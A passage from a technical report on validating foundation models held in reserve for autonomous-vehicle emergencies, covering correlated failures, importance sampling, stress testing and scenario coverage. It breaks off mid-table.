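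Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that this hope is mistaken even if the teams never speak to each other. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a version from a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. It measures how difficult the input is. Two independent teams both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives

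P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The term (E[*θ*])² is the probability that two versions fail together if their failures are independent. The variance, Var(*θ*), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so in any realistic task the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

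Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give a small example with five possible inputs. No version fails on the most common input, but each of the other four causes between 10% and 70% of versions to fail. A single version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were unrelated, two versions would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Once one version has failed, the other has a 64% chance of failing too, because the first failure strongly suggests that the input is hard.

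Similarly, an emergency-only system calls the model when an alarm indicates that the situation is probably too hard for the nominal controller. If the same things are hard for the model, it will do worse on real calls than it did on a broad set of test scenes.

But the two components are not versions of the same thing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to components that people build by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

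P(both fail) = E[*θ*_A] E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the first method in the five-input example were paired with another that also fails 0.58% of the time, but only on the common input that the first always gets right, the two would never fail together.

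This is the best theoretical case for keeping a foundation model in reserve. A path planner and a vision-language model are very different kinds of software, and the model may recognize a fire that the planner cannot. But thick fog will impair both if they depend on the same camera. Littlewood and colleagues warn that they see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and that engineers have to measure dependence. The equations alone cannot establish the sign of the covariance for a particular boat or drone.

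A backup can still be useful when its failures are not independent of the main system's. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. Yet groups of three that decided by majority were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were worse than some individual versions.

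### Higher stakes and less time

Emergencies tend to be more dangerous than ordinary driving, which makes it more important to know whether the stop or the model is the better response but doesn't favour either. People often treat this danger as a reason to keep an unproven model away from emergencies, but it increases the harm from any poor response, including the stop. If an emergency crash does five times the harm of a routine one, the example's totals become 2.6 for the stop and 1.1 for the model, and the model's advantage grows from 0.3 to 1.5. If the model had been the worse of the two, its disadvantage would have grown in the same way.

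Lists of approved actions are the usual answer to the worry about severity, but they still allow errors about meaning, as the harbour vessel's approved paths do. Kim and colleagues make the same point about filters on physical actions, which can limit distance or force but cannot detect when the context makes it dangerous to hand someone a knife. The share of total harm that comes from such errors has to be measured.

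Time pressure is a more specific problem for the model, which may need seconds to answer, whereas a fixed stop begins at once. A good answer that comes too late counts toward *p* just as a bad one does. Christensen and colleagues recommend a model that answers in under ten seconds and keeps reassessing, with a slower and more perceptive one for emergencies that leave time for it. A given model's speed is easy to measure, but the time that real emergencies allow is much harder to determine.

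### One model in every vehicle

A fleet operator will probably install the same model in every vehicle, and one event can affect many vehicles at once, as the San Francisco power cut did in December 2025. If 100 cars meet the same emergency and each has a 2% chance of choosing wrongly, the expected number of wrong choices is two, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, there is a 13% chance that no car chooses wrongly, and it is practically impossible for dozens to do so. If every copy of the model gives the same answer, there is a 2% chance that all 100 cars choose wrongly, and otherwise they all choose correctly.

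Shared errors therefore make failures happen together without changing their expected number. That can raise the total harm if a hundred simultaneous failures are worse than a hundred separate ones, as could well be the case when a hundred cars block the same few streets during a fire. Real fleets would fall somewhere between fully shared and fully independent errors, since each car views the scene from a different angle.

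A fixed stop is also identical in every vehicle, so a fleet that relies on it will fail all at once in any emergency where stopping is wrong. This is a strong objection to treating shared failure as peculiar to foundation models. But everyone can know in advance what the stop will do, so a city can plan for cars that halt when the traffic lights go out, which it can't do for a mistake that nobody has yet seen the model make.

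Asking a different company's model for a second opinion may catch fewer errors than operators hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The evidence for this comes from quizzes and forecasts rather than emergencies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

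The worst outcome for an emergency system is that two models agree on a wrong answer. When they disagree, the vehicle can at least stop or hold position, but when they choose the same bad path, nothing reveals the mistake. Models may make the same mistake because they learn from much of the same internet text. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about human programmers, who tend to misread a task in the same way if they learned from the same materials.

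*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) tested making components differ on purpose, the remedy that Littlewood and Miller's theory suggests. Networks with different architectures differed more in their predictions and in the parts of an image they relied on. But when each of the 364 possible trios from 14 image classifiers voted, most trios did worse than their best member. Averaging the networks' scores worked better than counting votes. A second model may therefore help, but the operator has to test the two models together.

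### The alternatives fail too

The case against keeping a model in reserve depends on how good the alternative is. Of the alternatives, a fixed stop has the strongest theoretical support. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) analysed a complex component paired with one simple enough that it may have no faults. If the complex component fails on 2% of demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one has any fault, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most 2% × 1%, or 0.02%. Multiplying probabilities misled the builders of multi-version software, but it is valid here because whether the simple component has a fault does not depend on how difficult the input is.

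The result applies where either component can bring the system to a safe state. Software that stops a car can be free of faults and still leave the car on a level crossing. The 5% in the worked example comes from emergencies like that, so simplifying the code won't reduce it. Littlewood and Rushby also extend their analysis to components that act when they shouldn't, which matters because any component that can stop a vehicle can also stop it needlessly.

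*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) has the robot try to brake first, then back up to its last safe position, then make a new plan, and only then call a human operator. Braking first makes sense because the designers assume that it is safe anywhere in the robot's operating range. The paper treats the frequency of these fallbacks as a result to report alongside the collision rate, since a robot that stops constantly can avoid collisions without completing any tasks.

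A remote human understands diver flags but may respond late. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels that point to takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations, and surveys of merchant ships that suggest it takes minutes. They also cite a study in which operators did worse supervising three vessels than one, and they know of no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several in realistic conditions. If each person watches many vessels to save labour, responses will be slowest when several vessels call at once.

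Running the model all the time would produce a much longer record, but mostly of ordinary driving, which provides little evidence about how the model handles fires. It would also give the model more chances to cause harm. At 30 miles per hour and one decision per second, a car makes 120 million decisions in a million miles. To match the 0.1 routine crashes in the example, the model could make no more than one crash-causing mistake in every 1.2 billion decisions. A model held in reserve would make ten decisions, and would do better than the fixed stop if it got more than 95% of them right.

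Designers can also combine these responses. Christensen and colleagues intend their model to cover the gap between the alarm and a human taking over, with holding position as the default. They accept that holding position is often good enough, and sometimes best, and see the risk in the few cases where it isn't good enough. For that vessel, the model has to do better than holding position for the 20 seconds to several minutes before someone picks up the joystick, but it doesn't have to outdo a skilled captain.

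## Estimating rare failures by simulation and importance sampling

The example fleet meets ten emergencies a week, but a computer can simulate thousands overnight. Engineers can also choose which emergencies to simulate, and it makes sense to simulate mostly conditions where the system is likely to fail. The failure rate will then be much higher in the tests than in use. *Importance sampling* is the standard way to correct for this.

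### The quantity to estimate

Each simulated run starts from a set of conditions *x*, such as the speeds of nearby cars and the errors in the sensor readings. To estimate a failure probability, engineers must first specify a distribution *f*(*x*), which describes how often each set of conditions occurs in normal use. They then estimate *p*, the probability that conditions drawn from *f* lead to a failure. This probability depends on *f* as well as on the vehicle.

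Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws *n* sets of conditions from *f* and counts the failures. The resulting estimate of *p* has a typical relative error of √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). Reducing this error to 10% therefore takes about 100/*p* runs, enough to produce about 100 failures.

Importance sampling draws the conditions from another distribution, *g*, which produces failures more often. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if conditions *x* lead to a failure and 0 if they don't. Then

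*p* = Σ *f*(*x*) *I*(*x*) = Σ *g*(*x*) [*f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] *I*(*x*)

The expression on the left adds up the probabilities of all the failing conditions. Multiplying and dividing by *g* leaves the total unchanged, but turns it into an average over runs drawn from *g*. (For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums.) After *n* such runs, the estimate is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) *I*(*xᵢ*), where *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)

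The ratio *w* is the *importance weight*. If *g* makes some conditions a thousand times more common than they really are, each failure under those conditions counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any *g* that gives every failing condition some chance of appearing.

The best possible *g* would draw only failures, in their true proportions. Every run would then have a weight of exactly *p*, so a single run would give *p*. But building this distribution requires already knowing *p*, so practical methods try to approximate that distribution.

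### A worked example, and how it goes wrong

Suppose that only one condition matters, a sensor error that follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that the system fails whenever the error exceeds 4. From standard tables, the probability of failure is 3.2 in 100,000. Plain simulation would need about 3.2 million runs to estimate this probability with a 10% relative error.

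Now draw the errors from a normal distribution centred on 4, with the same spread. Half of the runs will fail. The weight is the ratio of the two bell curves:

*w*(*x*) = e^(−*x*²/2) / e^(−(*x*−4)²/2) = e^(8 − 4*x*)

A failure at 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one at 5 counts as 0.000006, because such large errors are much rarer in reality than in the simulation. The variance of a single weighted run is about 4.5*p*². Dividing 4.5 by the square of the 10% target gives 450 runs, about 7,000 times fewer than plain simulation needs.

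Suppose the system also fails when the error is below −4, and nobody has noticed. The true failure probability is then twice as high, at 6.3 in 100,000. But fewer than one run in 10¹⁵ drawn around 4 will land below −4. Such a run would have a weight of at least 26 billion, which is why the estimate is still right on average. In practice, the engineers will get half the true value with an apparent error of 10%. Running 100 times as many simulations would give the same wrong answer with an apparent error of 1%.

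| System fails when the error is | Runs drawn around | True probability | Typical estimate from 450 runs | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 4 | 4 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 10% |
| above 4 or below −4 | 4 | 6.3 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 10% |
| above 4 or below −4 | 4 and −4, half each | 6.3 in 100,000 | 6.3 in 100,000 | 10% |

As the last row shows, the remedy is easy and needs no extra runs for anyone who knows about both regions. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this example. It shows that the usual diagnostic, which compares the spread of the weighted results with their average, will probably look healthy even though the estimate is far too low. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives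 an exact condition for avoiding the problem: the number of runs must be large compared with the ratio of a typical failure's weight to *p*. For failures below −4, that ratio is over 400 trillion. Nobody can check the condition for a failure region they don't know exists.

A mistake in *f* can also make the estimate badly wrong. If the true spread of the sensor errors is 1.2 instead of 1, the chance of an error above 4 rises from 3.2 to 43 in 100,000, more than 13 times as high. More runs will not reveal the mistake, because the simulation still estimates the probability under the wrong distribution. The engineers can check how much the assumed spread matters without running more simulations. They can recalculate the weights of the same 450 runs with the wider bell curve, which gives the new probability with a relative error of about 8%. To know which spread is correct, they need measurements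 from real sensors, including some of the rare large errors.

### Searching for the dangerous conditions

In a driving simulator with hundreds of variables, engineers usually don't know where the failures are, so they have to search for a good *g*. The *cross-entropy method* does this in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current *g*, which at the start is just *f*.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure, and set a temporary threshold that only the worst tenth, say, have crossed.
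3. Weight those runs by *f*/*g* and adjust *g* to fit them.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches real failure, then draw a fresh batch from the final *g* and calculate the weighted estimate.

In the worked example, with large batches, the centre of *g* would move from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.2.

Engineers began applying importance sampling to automated cars about a decade ago. Ding Zhao and colleagues called it "accelerated evaluation", a name that Arief and colleagues later adopted. The first uses of the cross-entropy method in this field covered simple lane changes and car-following in two dimensions. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) extended the method to a complete driving system with simulated camera images. They recreated about two kilometres of a California motorway with six vehicles,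 one of them under test. They trained neural networks on recordings of traffic there to imitate human drivers. The search covered around 500 variables, including 404 that set the other drivers' behaviour.

The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For one near-collision threshold, 1.3 million plain runs gave a probability of 81 in a million. A sample of 100,000 runs from the cross-entropy method gave 66 per million, with a standard error of 15, while 100,000 plain runs gave 100, with a standard error of 32. The gain is useful but far smaller than the 7,000-fold saving in the worked example, partly because the team restricted how far *g* could move to keep the weights stable and the drivers realistic. The search also showed that the motorway became dangerous when the other cars boxed in the car under test and the cars behind went 20% faster.

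Shuo Feng's research group has focused on the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the group predicts the chance of an imminent failure in a simulated moon lander and a walking robot. The last stage of training uses only episodes that end in a critical event, so that uneventful ones don't outweigh them.

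*Subset simulation*, also called multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones and needs no weights. In the worked example, a tenth of all errors exceed 1.28, a tenth of those exceed 2.33, a tenth of those exceed 3.09, and a tenth of those exceed 3.72. About 32% of the errors above 3.72 are also above 4. Multiplying these fractions gives a probability of 3.2 in 100,000.

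To estimate each fraction, the engineers take the runs that passed the previous threshold, change each one slightly, and keep the changes that stay past the threshold, using an acceptance rule that preserves the proportions of *f*. If every run were independent, reaching a 10% error would take about 19,000 runs in total. In practice it takes more, because the altered runs resemble the ones they came from. Any failure region with no surviving runs at an early threshold is likely to be left out of the estimate.

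### Guarding against missed regions

Arief and colleagues measured these methods' errors on problems with known answers. In a two-variable test with two separate groups of failures, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with an apparent error below 5%. Subset simulation's estimates were 30 to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell curves, but the user has to know how many are needed.

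Their own method estimates an upper bound on *p* instead of its exact value. It assumes that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success. For instance, if a car can safely follow a lead car that brakes at a certain rate, it can also do so when the lead car brakes more gently. Each safe run therefore shows that all milder conditions are safe too. The method treats all other conditions as possible failures, so it cannot leave out a real one. A neural network then draws a simpler boundary that still encloses this whole area. Finally, the method finds the most likely point in each part of the enclosed area, places a bell curve on each one, and calculates an ordinary importance-sampling estimate.

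One test of the new method simulated a car following a human driver who changes acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute. Plain simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The new method could check whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million with about 1,000 runs, which took 400 seconds. Plain simulation would have taken an estimated 3.7 months.

The assumption is reasonable for braking but much less so for a foundation model in an emergency. A model may recognise a large fire on a landing pad but miss a small one, which makes the more extreme condition the easier one. The guarantee would then fail in the kind of case engineers most want to find.

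Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, offer a bound that needs no such assumption. They draw a fixed share of the runs from the original *f* and the rest from a distribution aimed at known problem regions. If half the runs come from *f*, no weight can exceed 2, because the combined distribution *g* is everywhere at least half of *f*. This cap lets them prove an upper limit on *p* at a chosen confidence level, even if some failures lie outside the known problem regions.

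The guarantee requires enough extra runs to cancel most of the reduction in runs. In the worked example with only the upper failure region, Dietrich and colleagues' formula takes about 250,000 runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 10,000. Half of those runs come from *f* and would include about four errors below −4, so the bound would still hold if there were failures there. But 150,000 plain runs would support the same claim about 95% of the time. The bound does better when engineers want a close estimate of the true value, because its margin can shrink almost in proportion to the number of runs instead of its square root. Dietrich and colleagues found this kind of faster convergence in simulated braking.

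Gao and Karniadakis (2025) take a more practical approach in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*. Their version of the cross-entropy method begins with about 20 component distributions and removes those it doesn't need, so nobody has to guess the number of failure regions. It also draws some runs from a distribution that produces extreme values more often, and gradually reduces their share. In their tests, it was faster and more accurate than the version they started from. It is less likely to overlook a failure region, but it can't guarantee that it has found them all.

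### Finding failures without measuring them

Some methods look for failures without estimating how often they happen. *Adaptive stress testing* trains a second piece of software to make the vehicle crash. At each moment of a simulated drive, this adversary adds error to what the vehicle perceives. It earns more reward for likely errors than for unlikely ones, and receives a penalty if the drive ends without a collision. The penalty is larger if the vehicles never came close. The adversary therefore learns to look for the most plausible sequence of errors that ends in a crash.

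*Diffusion-based failure sampling* aims to find a variety of failures. It starts with a batch of random error sequences, keeps the most dangerous, and trains a diffusion model on them. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into new examples that resemble their training data. The trained model produces another batch, and the process repeats with a stricter threshold for danger. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), the method's samples matched the true mix of failures better than those of rival methods on five test problems with up to 1,200 variables. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method on sensor errors that cause collisions. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures of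 two common types and too many of a rare type.

Until recently, researchers had tried both techniques almost entirely on simple driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics to try them on a commercial system. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At 50 metres, the error along the road has a standard deviation of two metres.

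Under these conditions, a simple driver model that researchers often use as a stand-in crashed in 40% of plain simulations. The commercial software didn't crash in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. The team then trained each search method on 1,000 runs and tested it on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a crash in 95% of the test runs, and diffusion-based sampling in 3%.

Only the 2,000 plain runs are evidence about probability, and they show with 95% confidence that the truck fails in fewer than 0.15% of such cut-ins. The other two results are not failure rates, because both methods were designed to make the truck crash. The 0.15% limit applies to the error distribution in the simulation, which the team chose to represent the worst sensors that a safety requirement would allow, so real sensors that meet the requirement should do better.

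Adaptive stress testing found the most crashes, but it was in some ways less informative than diffusion-based sampling because it kept finding much the same crash and relied on far less likely errors. The nine crashes from diffusion-based sampling were more varied. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and Warner and colleagues classed the other five as failures of the planning software. An engineer can start fixing those five without knowing how common they are, but a regulator deciding whether the truck is safe enough still needs to know the probability of a crash.

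Engineers could in principle use a search method to choose *g* and then apply importance weights, but Warner and colleagues did not. Doing so would require calculating the probability that the search method generates each error sequence. Adaptive stress testing also tends to search one-sidedly, so missed regions would be a serious concern.

### Starting from the emergency

A foundation model held in reserve is rarely called, and ideally it fails on few of those calls. If the example fleet's model fails on 1% of calls, it will fail about once every ten million miles, and a plain simulation of ordinary driving would need a billion miles to produce 100 failures. A simulation that starts at the moment of the call needs only 10,000 emergencies to produce the same number, and even a model as slow as the drone's GPT-4 could answer those in just over two days. Engineers can therefore manage without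 any of the search methods when the failure probability is around 1%.

Simulations that start when the foundation model is called leave out emergencies that the trigger misses. To include them, engineers have to simulate emergencies, run the trigger on each one, and count a missed emergency that ends badly as a failure.

They also need to know how often each kind of emergency occurs. If kind *k* makes up a share *sₖ* of demands and the system fails on a fraction *pₖ* of that kind, the failure probability per demand is

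*p* = Σ *sₖpₖ*

This is importance sampling with one weight for each kind of emergency. In the earlier example, fires made up a quarter of the harbour vessel's test scenes but only 0.1% of real demands. Each fire scene therefore has a weight of 0.004, and each of the other 30 scenes a weight of 1.33. With these weights, the two failures on fires give the estimate of one in 5,000.

The estimate of one in 5,000 is very uncertain, because the 30 scenes without fires represent 99.9% of real demands, and 30 successes in a row are consistent with a failure probability of nearly 10%. The estimate looks precise only because the failures were all in fire scenes, which have small weights. The next hundred test scenes would be much more useful if they were ordinary emergencies rather than more fires.

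Simulation can estimate *pₖ* as precisely as anyone wants for the simulated version of the emergency, but it can't supply *sₖ*. That has to come from outside records, which will contain few cases of rare kinds. If three of the fleet's first 299 real emergencies are fires, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. For a model that fails on a fifth of fires, fires would then contribute between 0.04 and 0.6 percentage points to the overall failure probability, and simulating more fires would not narrow that range.

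Finer weighting within each kind of emergency is harder still. Dietrich and colleagues' method requires a formula for the probability of any set of conditions. Engineers can write one for a sensor error, but nobody has one for a scene such as a burning boat beside a diver's flag at dusk. Engineers can at best collect or generate scenes that seem typical, so the result depends on their judgement and the simulator's realism.

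In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals for reducing the road testing that automatic emergency braking, a much simpler emergency function, requires. They found that several approaches had potential, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing.

The cross-entropy method, subset simulation and adaptive stress testing are hard to apply to a foundation model because they need a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. A model that picks an escape path by number is either right or wrong, so its answer doesn't provide such a measure. One possible substitute is the probability that the model assigned to the wrong answer, which recent work on language models uses in a similar way.

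### When the same scene gets different answers

Language models usually choose each word at random from a list of likely ones, so a model may respond differently if shown the same emergency twice. A model with a 1% failure rate could fail every time on one scene in a hundred, or fail at random one time in a hundred on every scene. If the failures are random, asking three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the rate to about 0.03%, but this would not help if the model always fails on the same scenes.

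Repeating each scene many times will show which is the case, unless the bad answer is extremely rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of outputs as rare as one in a billion. Here the conditions *x* are the random choices the model makes while writing, *f* is the original model, and *g* is a copy with slightly altered parameters. Each word has a ratio, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, and the output's weight is the product of these ratios. Small differences multiply, so a long output can easily have an enormous weight.

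The method trains the copy in rounds. In each round, the copy generates a batch of outputs, and the method then adjusts the copy to make the rare event more likely, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model. The adjustment uses a graded signal, such as the probability of a particular word at each position, so training can begin before the event has ever occurred. If the weights become too uneven, the method increases the penalty. After training, the copy generates a fresh batch, and the method uses the original model's probabilities to calculate the weights.

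Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 rare events with two small language models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment, so they could calculate the correct probability independently. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, in outputs 50 words or fragments long, their method needed about 1,100 outputs to get within a factor of ten of the correct probability 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed 92 million. Even including the computing used to train the copy, their method took roughly 950 times less computing than plain sampling.

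Accuracy to within a factor of ten is coarse, but it is enough to tell one in a thousand from one in a million. The method did less well on events that required three words in any order, where it reduced computing by a factor of about 11 at most. For a sequence of words with a probability of one in 400, it used about 60 times more computing than plain sampling, because of the training. Yang and colleagues also warn that the copy may still miss some ways of reaching the event, because well-behaved weights do not guarantee that it covers ways it has never produced.

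One-in-a-billion outputs matter much more for a model that runs all the time than for one held in reserve. At one decision per second, a thousand cars would make a billion decisions in under 12 days. The example fleet, which makes about 520 emergency calls a year, would take nearly two million years to make a billion calls. For a reserve model, errors that occur once in a hundred or a thousand calls matter more, and measuring them by plain repetition takes less effort.

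Another advantage of limiting the model to a numbered list is that the model calculates a probability for every option before choosing a number. Yang and colleagues used these internal probabilities to obtain their correct answers. If the harbour vessel's model answered with a number immediately, an engineer with access to the probabilities could read off the chance of each path from a single run. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities depend on what it wrote, so the engineer would have to average them over many samples of reasoning. Customers can't see these probabilities for some commercial models, and can alter a copy's parameters for only a few, so an operator who calls a model over the network may have to ask the same question thousands of times.

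## Scenario-based testing and the realism of simulated emergencies

Asking a model the same question thousands of times helps only if the scene in the question resembles a real emergency. Testers have to choose what the scene contains and make it look and behave as it would on the road. Vehicle engineers organise this work around the *scenario*, a description of a situation with parameters they can vary.

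### From a sentence to a test

Engineers usually build a scenario in three steps. They start with a description in words, such as "the vehicle comes upon a burning car that blocks its lane". They then list what could vary and give each item a range. Finally, they pick one value from each range to produce a test that a simulator can run.

| What varies | Range | One concrete test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the approaching vehicle | 20 to 60 mph | 40 mph |
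| Distance at which the fire comes into view | 30 to 200 metres | 80 metres |
| Stage of the fire | thin smoke, flames under the bonnet, whole car alight | thin smoke |
| Wind | along the road, or across it either way | across the oncoming lane |
| Next oncoming car | 2 to 20 seconds away | 6 seconds away |
| People | none, beside the car, in the oncoming lane | one beside the car |
| Light | day, dusk, night | dusk |

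*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as the tested vehicle's starting state plus everything its surroundings will do. The vehicle then drives itself through the scenario, and a program called an *oracle* marks the result as a pass or a fail, often according to whether there was a collision. That rule is too weak for the burning car, because a vehicle that stops next to the flames with passengers inside would pass if it hit nothing. Someone has to decide how close to the fire is too close, and whether waiting in the smoke counts as a failure.

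### What coverage measures

*Coverage* is the extent to which a set of tests includes the situations that a vehicle could face. Complete coverage is impractical even for small tables. Ten features with five values each have 9.8 million combinations, and a model as slow as the drone's GPT-4 would need nearly six years to answer them one at a time. Testers often require only that every pair of values from different features appears in some test, which takes a few dozen tests. But 40 tests can include at most 40 of the 125 ways to combine the values of any three features. A failure that occurs only when thin smoke, dusk and a person in the road appear together would probably go unnoticed.

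Engineers therefore have to infer what happens between the points they test. Li and colleagues identify two assumptions behind this inference. One is that a vehicle that passes a hard test will also pass easier versions of it. The other is that a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point would also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested did not satisfy these assumptions. They conclude that nobody can currently obtain strong enough guarantees for such systems, and recommend designing autopilots so that the assumptions hold. A language model that answers the same question differently on two occasions is unlikely to satisfy these assumptions.

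Tests chosen at random can also miss uncommon road layouts. Li and colleagues point out that the ten built-in maps of Carla, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so random routes seldom reach one.

All these measures count only the features in the table. The burning-car table has no row for fuel running downhill under the waiting traffic, for a lorry loaded with fireworks, or for a police officer waving cars past the flames. A team could test every combination and report 100% coverage without testing any of these.

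According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA requires proof that testing leaves no critical gaps within an AI component's operational design domain. They add that this proof is difficult to provide with existing methods when there are many parameters. Even a successful proof would apply only within the stated domain, and some of the emergencies for which designers want a foundation model lie outside it.

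Engineers can use past records to estimate roughly how much is missing. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, published a simple way to do this. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about equal to the share of past events that were the only one of their kind. If 60 of the example fleet's first 299 emergencies were one-offs, about one in five future emergencies would be of a kind not yet on record. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide the kinds, and it doesn't identify the missing ones. But a team whose table is full can use it to detect that coverage is still poor.

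### Where scenarios come from

Crash records are an obvious source of test scenarios. Li and colleagues cite work by NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, that extracts the patterns of movement that precede crashes. These records over-represent situations that human drivers handle badly. A driver who stops well short of a burning car and turns round usually does not appear in them, yet a foundation model might handle that situation badly.

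Fleet recordings also include encounters that ended well. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from the robotaxi company Zoox for deciding which recordings to simulate. A neural network learns to fill in hidden parts of recorded scenes, and software uses what it learned to group similar scenes. One group contains left turns blocked by a pedestrian or cyclist, and another contains double-parked cars. A second network predicts how likely each scene is to end in a collision when simulated. The method favours difficult scenes but still draws on every group, and it weights the results by how common each group is.

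This avoids using most of the budget on near-copies of an empty road. But the network's input includes only road layouts, traffic signals and the tracked positions and types of objects, not camera images. A stationary car on fire and one with a flat tyre could therefore produce almost the same input. The difficulty scores also come from collisions involving Zoox's own software, and the situations that are difficult for a foundation model may be different.

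Expert hazard analysis can include events that have never happened. A team asks what could go wrong with the road, the vehicle, its load and the people nearby. Li and colleagues describe a more systematic version in which software combines items from a formal list of concepts. If the team also designed the nominal controller or the trigger, as may be the case, anything it overlooked is likely to be missing from both the vehicle and its tests.

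Adversarial search takes ordinary traffic and makes it more dangerous. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that first finds the few vehicles whose movements matter most. A small language model removes unsuitable ones, such as parked cars that block nothing. A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic then steers the rest towards a collision, with a penalty for straying too far from realistic driving. The paper reports that this improved the discovery of collisions by 9.01% on one public dataset and by up to 21.43% on another, compared with the strongest rival methods. However, a search that stays close to recorded traffic will tend to leave out behaviour that is rare in the recordings, such as drivers reversing down the road or abandoning their vehicles near a burning car.

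Mobileye, an Israeli driving-technology company, combines fleet recordings with generated video. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the company's in-house tool Meteor, an AI agent that searches for kinds of scene in which a driving model fails. Meteor examines a failure and proposes a cause. In one example, the driving model seemed to give a pedestrian too little weight unless the head, torso and legs were all visible. The agent then searched millions of hours of footage for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the model does much worse on the retrieved scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds the scenes to the training data. When there is too little footage, it generates realistic video, including versions at night or in snow.

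Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua explain the purpose with a motorcyclist lying in the road. If the system fails every time but the event is extremely rare, the failures barely affect the average error, so ordinary training does little to correct them. Their method instead looks for the kind of scene with the worst average error:

max over *s* of E[loss on variations of *s*]

Here *s* is a kind of scene, and the average is over many variations of it, so a single odd image or wrong label doesn't dominate the result. Averaging within one kind of scene suits a model held in reserve, because the model's overall record can hide a consistent weakness. But Mobileye's framework defines a reproducible failure as a scenario that the agent can name, so it misses failures the agent can't describe. The essay gives examples of what Meteor has found but doesn't estimate how much it misses.

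Guo and colleagues, like Mobileye, feed the failures they find back into training. This is a sensible way to improve a vehicle, but those scenes can no longer serve as independent tests of it. Holding back a few variations isn't enough, since a model trained on 900 images of burning cars will probably do well on another 100. To learn how the model handles unfamiliar emergencies, the team has to keep whole kinds of emergency out of training.

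### Tests that no vehicle could pass, and tests that any vehicle could

A search rewarded for causing crashes may produce unfair ones, for instance by having another car swerve into the tested vehicle when it has no room to escape. Li and colleagues collected several studies that checked who was to blame for simulated crashes.

| Method of generating tests | Simulated crashes | Not the tested vehicle's fault |
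|---|---|---|
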